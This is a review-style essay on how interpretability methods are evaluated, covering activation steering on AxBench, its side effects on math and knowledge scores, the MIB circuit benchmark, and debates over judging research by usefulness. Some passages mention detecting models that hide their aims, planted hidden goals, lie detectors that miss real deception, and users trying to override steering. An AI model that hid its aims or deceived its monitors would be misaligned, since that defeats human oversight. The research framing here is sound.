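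The last two rows show that recognizing a concept and producing it can depend on different features. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to choose the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly but steering got slightly worse.

### Later results on the same benchmark

Wu and colleagues suspected that the autoencoders failed partly because of poor labels. The concepts came from automatically generated feature labels, which often described particular words and missed more abstract ideas. Later researchers improved the scores by choosing features differently.

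According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), most features in the Gemma models either respond to a concept in the input or strongly affect the output, and only a few do both. Labels usually describe the text that activates a feature, so an accurate label can still be a poor guide to steering. Keeping only features with a strong effect on the output nearly tripled the steering score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a further gain from ranking features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. In both cases, a causal measurement helped identify which labeled features would work for steering.

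Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by subject. They gave a feature a tag such as "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. After filtering, they kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site. Features from several sites steered about as well as LoRA had for Wu and colleagues. Adding a causal filter improved results only modestly, so the evidence comparing labels with causal selection is mixed.

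This comparison was easier for feature steering than the original one, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a well-matched feature. An engineer usually starts with a concept and may find no such feature. Prompting's score also rose on the new concepts, and it stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair competitor, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters for studying what autoencoders have learned, but an engineer choosing a tool has no reason to ignore the model's training. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and see more use for it in checking labels than in products.

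The strongest challenge to prompting came from a method that imitates it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. Their method adjusts the amount for each token:

new activation = activation + α × λ × direction, where λ = max(0, w · activation + b)

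Here α sets the overall strength, and training finds the direction, the weights w and the constant b. When λ is 0, the token's activation doesn't change. The best version applied this at every layer and learned to reproduce the activations that prompting causes. The table compares several methods on one AxBench setting, layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, original selection | 0.191 |
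| Autoencoder features, selected by effect on output | 0.546 |
| LoRA | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 |
| Prompting | 1.075 |
| Imitating prompting at every layer | 1.120 |

On Gemma-2-2B, the imitation scored 0.871 and prompting scored 0.731. The imitation was better at including the concept, but its answers were noticeably less relevant. The researchers didn't have to interpret the learned directions, but they designed the method using knowledge of the model's internals, gained by looking at where prompts change activations.

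Steering can also improve results when combined with prompting. In a test of formatting instructions on Gemma-2-9B, Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompting alone succeeded 85.7 percent of the time and the best steering method alone 71.9 percent. The best combination of the two reached 93.1 percent with almost no loss of coherence. An engineer who can use both should therefore compare the combination with prompting alone.

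### What the steering score leaves out

AxBench rates the steered answers, but a model also has to keep its other abilities. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested steered models on short versions of GSM8K (grade-school math) and MMLU (academic knowledge). They compared the usual approach, adding a vector at every token, with adding one at only four prompt tokens. These are the accuracies for Gemma-2-9B, in percent, with vectors trained on the standard language-modeling objective.

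| Method | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.0 | 74.0 |
| Prompting | 88.6 | 62.1 |
| Vector at every token | 8.6 | 54.2 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 68.4 | 55.4 |

Applying the vector at every token gave a respectable AxBench score of 0.821 but nearly destroyed the model's ability to do math. Some loss is understandable, because having to mention a bridge in every answer makes the task harder. Even prompting lowered both scores, though it did far less harm.

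The ranking changed when Bao and colleagues added user requests to override the steering by leaving the concept out. Vectors applied at every token were the most resistant to these requests, and prompting was the least. AxBench alone can't settle which method a developer should choose. A developer who wants a model to adopt a harmless style would probably choose prompting, while one who expects hostile users might accept some loss of ability in exchange for robustness.

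The minimum quality required of answers can also change the result of a comparison. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) raised the minimum ratings for fluency and following instructions from 1.0 to 1.5 out of 2. The reported gap in improvement over the unsteered model then shrank from 186 to 46 percentage points, because the strongest steering methods lost the most. At a minimum of 1.7, no concept was left on which every method qualified, so the methods could not all be compared on the same concepts.

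### Finding components well

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how accurately methods find the parts of a model responsible for a behavior. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out which of two people received an object. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B.

One half of the benchmark concerns circuits. A method ranks the connections between components, and the testers keep only the highest-ranked ones. They replace the signals on the other connections with those from a contrasting prompt, then measure how strongly the model still prefers the right answer:

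faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

If the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 in the empty circuit and 4 in the chosen circuit, faithfulness is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. The testers repeat this calculation for circuits containing between 0.1 and 100 percent of the connections, so a method can't score well just because one circuit size happens to suit it.

Mueller and colleagues compute two scores from the results because researchers want circuits for two purposes. The first, the area under the faithfulness curve, is higher when a method finds connections that help the model do the task. It can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out interfering connections may outperform the whole model. The second, the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, suits researchers who want to reproduce everything the model does on the task, including its tendency toward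 errors.

The benchmark includes random circuits as a control. On the task about who received an object, random circuits in GPT-2 had an average distance of 0.75 (lower is better), compared with 0.03 for a leading method that estimates effects from gradients. On the harder science questions, the best distance in Llama was 0.18, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. Exact patching, which measures each connection's effect instead of estimating it, sometimes did worse than the estimate. In Qwen-2.5, exact patching had a distance of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for the estimate. Exact patching is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, and removing many together can have a different effect.

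The other half of the benchmark tests how well methods find where a model represents an intermediate step, such as carrying a one in addition. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry, but 30 + 47 does not. If a tester copies the supposed carry signal from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. At the best layer in Llama, this worked in 65 percent of cases with a set of directions trained for the purpose, 58 percent with selected ordinary neurons, and 55 percent with autoencoder features. Across the benchmark, autoencoder features were no better than neurons.

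New entries soon improved the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several methods helped find circuits, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of examples. A more flexible search for where Llama represents the country a city belongs to raised success at the best layer from 64 to 79 percent. But Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible search may itself learn to compute the country instead of finding where the model represents it. One possible check is to run the same search on an untrained network, where it should fail.

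These scores measure localization, and a good location may still be of little use. In Hase and colleagues' editing experiments, for example, tracing measured a real effect but barely helped to choose a layer to edit. The benchmark does not include repairing a model, comparing the repair with fine-tuning, or checking for side effects. Its tests of intermediate steps also leave out examples that the model gets wrong, which are often the ones an engineer cares about. A useful next experiment would use the best and worst methods on this benchmark to choose components for the same repair, then check whether the better locations lead to better repairs.

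### Three proposals for judging the research

In 2023, Stephen Casper proposed an engineering standard under which researchers would judge interpretability tools by how useful they are for practical problems. His group also tested whether people could rediscover triggers planted in image classifiers. Orgad and colleagues cite Casper's argument that weak evaluation has slowed the development of practical tools.

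In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned a similar view into a way of choosing research projects. A project should have an important long-term goal and a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that stands in for the goal. If the goal is to catch a future model hiding its aims, the proxy might be to discover an aim that other researchers have planted in a current model. To check a proxy, the DeepMind researchers imagine succeeding at it. If success wouldn't convince them that they were closer to the goal, they need another task.

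The team drew this lesson partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. The researchers struggled to interpret better scores because no one knew how accurate an autoencoder had to be to be useful. They learned more from trying to detect harmful requests, because they could compare the results with those of an ordinary probe.

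Under the team's simplest-method-first rule, researchers should prompt the model, read its written reasoning, and try steering and probes before building anything complicated. This applies even if they chose the problem because they expected studying the model's internals to help. If the standard methods fail on a task that matters, researchers have a good reason to develop a new one. The rule allows complex methods that demonstrably work, including ones based on detailed reverse engineering.

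The team also allows exploration without a task, but with a time limit. It usually aims for signs of progress within two weeks, after which the researchers should look for a task on which their finding helps. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the model's audit, puts less emphasis on tasks. It explores a puzzling behavior freely and uses an objective task mainly as a final check.

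Orgad and colleagues set out broader criteria in 2026. They call an interpretability finding actionable if it leads someone to make a decision, outside interpretability research, that they would not otherwise have made. A paper can be specific about that decision without having tested it, so they judge specificity and testing separately. Even researchers who say they are interested in practical use find the standard hard to meet. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

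Orgad and colleagues require methods that change a model to outperform prompting, fine-tuning or other standard methods. The gains should carry over to other settings, and the change should not harm unrelated abilities. For explanations, they also ask whether the intended audience benefits. For example, a doctor using a diagnostic model should make better or faster decisions with the explanation than without it. The explanation should also stay much the same when the input changes slightly. An explanation can describe the model correctly and still fail because the doctor can't understand it. Orgad and colleagues note that earlier studies have not found that explanations reliably improve people's performance.

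Sometimes the goal of interpretability is human understanding itself. Orgad and colleagues cite a project that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which plays better than any person, and taught them to grandmasters. The grandmasters had to learn ideas they could use in their own games, so knowing which components produced AlphaZero's moves would not have been enough.

### Objections to judging by usefulness

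David Bau, who worked on the fact-editing method ROME, has defended curiosity-driven research. According to Orgad and colleagues, he argues that nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful, so researchers should not limit themselves to those with an obvious application. Orgad and colleagues largely agree. They don't require every project to have an immediate use, but they want researchers to keep track of what their findings make possible.

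A commenter on the DeepMind team's proposal took the objection further, arguing that the most important breakthroughs almost never come from a plan for how the work will change the world. Newton, for example, could not have predicted the effects of mechanics, especially before developing the theory. A requirement to show results within ten years, let alone two weeks, might have ruled out his work.

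Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, which could greatly reduce the risks from AI even if no one finds a complete solution. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also helped drive the AI development that now worries safety researchers. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected work may produce the largest discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to support. But the team thinks curiosity-driven work is already overrepresented because many researchers enjoy it, so an additional researcher would probably do more good on a practical problem.

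Neither side has a good way to measure that balance. Many investigations driven by curiosity led nowhere, and examples of famous discoveries omit them. Counting recent practical successes misses work that may take decades to become useful. The argument from Newton is a good reason to fund some research without a planned use, but it gives little help in deciding how much to fund or which projects to choose.

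Researchers may also become good at the proxy and lose sight of the goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a badly designed test and miss real deception. The team proposes to keep looking for ways a method could do well on the proxy without serving the goal, and to replace the proxy when they find one. The steering vectors that scored well on AxBench while ruining a model's math show how easily this can happen, and that a second test can expose the problem.

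Leo Gao's defense of ambitious reverse engineering raises a harder problem for tests on present models, which is that a method could lose to prompting today and still be the one that works on very different future systems. The DeepMind team replies that the useful results so far have come from very incomplete understanding. They suspect that some clear structure drives much of a model's behavior, alongside a long tail of messy rules that may never have a tidy explanation. They can't rule out that more time and investment would change this, and they would keep ambitious reverse engineering as one approach among several. They add that if future systems were completely different, much other research on current models would also fail to carry over.

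### Adoption and scientific value

Part of this dispute comes from confusing the claim that an engineer should adopt a method only if it beats the baselines with the claim that research must beat them to be worth doing.

The first claim is nearly always right if the comparison covers everything the engineer cares about. A method with a lower average score may still be worth using if it takes less compute, makes different mistakes from the existing method, or works where the baseline isn't available. Anthropic's probe, for example, was useful largely because running it alongside a text classifier took so little extra compute. But understanding how a repair works doesn't justify deploying it if it works less well and does more damage than the alternative.

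The second claim is much harder to defend. Orgad and colleagues describe early work that interpreted feed-forward layers as a lookup memory. This work encouraged later researchers to develop editing methods such as ROME, though it didn't propose a specific repair itself. They also credit the discovery of induction heads with influencing Mamba, a language-model design that competes with the transformer. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the last time. Mamba's designers learned from this discovery about an ability that earlier models of Mamba's type lacked. Neither discovery would have outperformed fine-tuning when it was new.

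A researcher can therefore defend a project whose method performs worse than prompting, but not by claiming that the method is ready to use. The project needs some other evidence of success, because without it no one can tell an early discovery from a convincing but wrong explanation of the network.

### Testing understanding by prediction

A prediction can provide that evidence even when the work has no application yet. The DeepMind team counts even a simple statement like "this intervention will have that effect" as a proxy task, provided the researchers derive it from their explanation and it could turn out false. The carry experiment is a good example because the model would be unlikely to answer 32 without the intervention.

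Such a test also needs a baseline, because someone who has only seen a model's outputs can often guess what it will do next. An explanation should get credit only for improving on that guess. Three tools for reading activations failed this standard in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, because Claude predicted the effects of prompt changes equally well without them.

Suppose researchers believe they understand how a model decides that a customer is angry. They write down predictions for 200 new cases, including translated messages and ablations they have never tried. They then ask three groups of people to predict the same results. All the groups see the same examples of the model's behavior, but one also reads the explanation and another reads an equally detailed false one. These figures are invented:

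| What the group received | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 62 |
| Examples and a false explanation | 64 |
| Examples and the researchers' explanation | 81 |

The false explanation serves as a control, like random components in a test of an edit. If it had raised accuracy to 80 percent, the benefit would probably have come from making people think harder about the cases. But accuracy was 17 points higher with the researchers' explanation than with the false one, so the content of the researchers' explanation seems to be true of the model in ways that matter for the new cases.

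The researchers could also give the same task to a program that uses measurements of the model's components without a description in words. If the program also predicted 81 percent of the cases correctly, the explanation would still have taught people something about the model, but an engineer who needed only the predictions could use the program.
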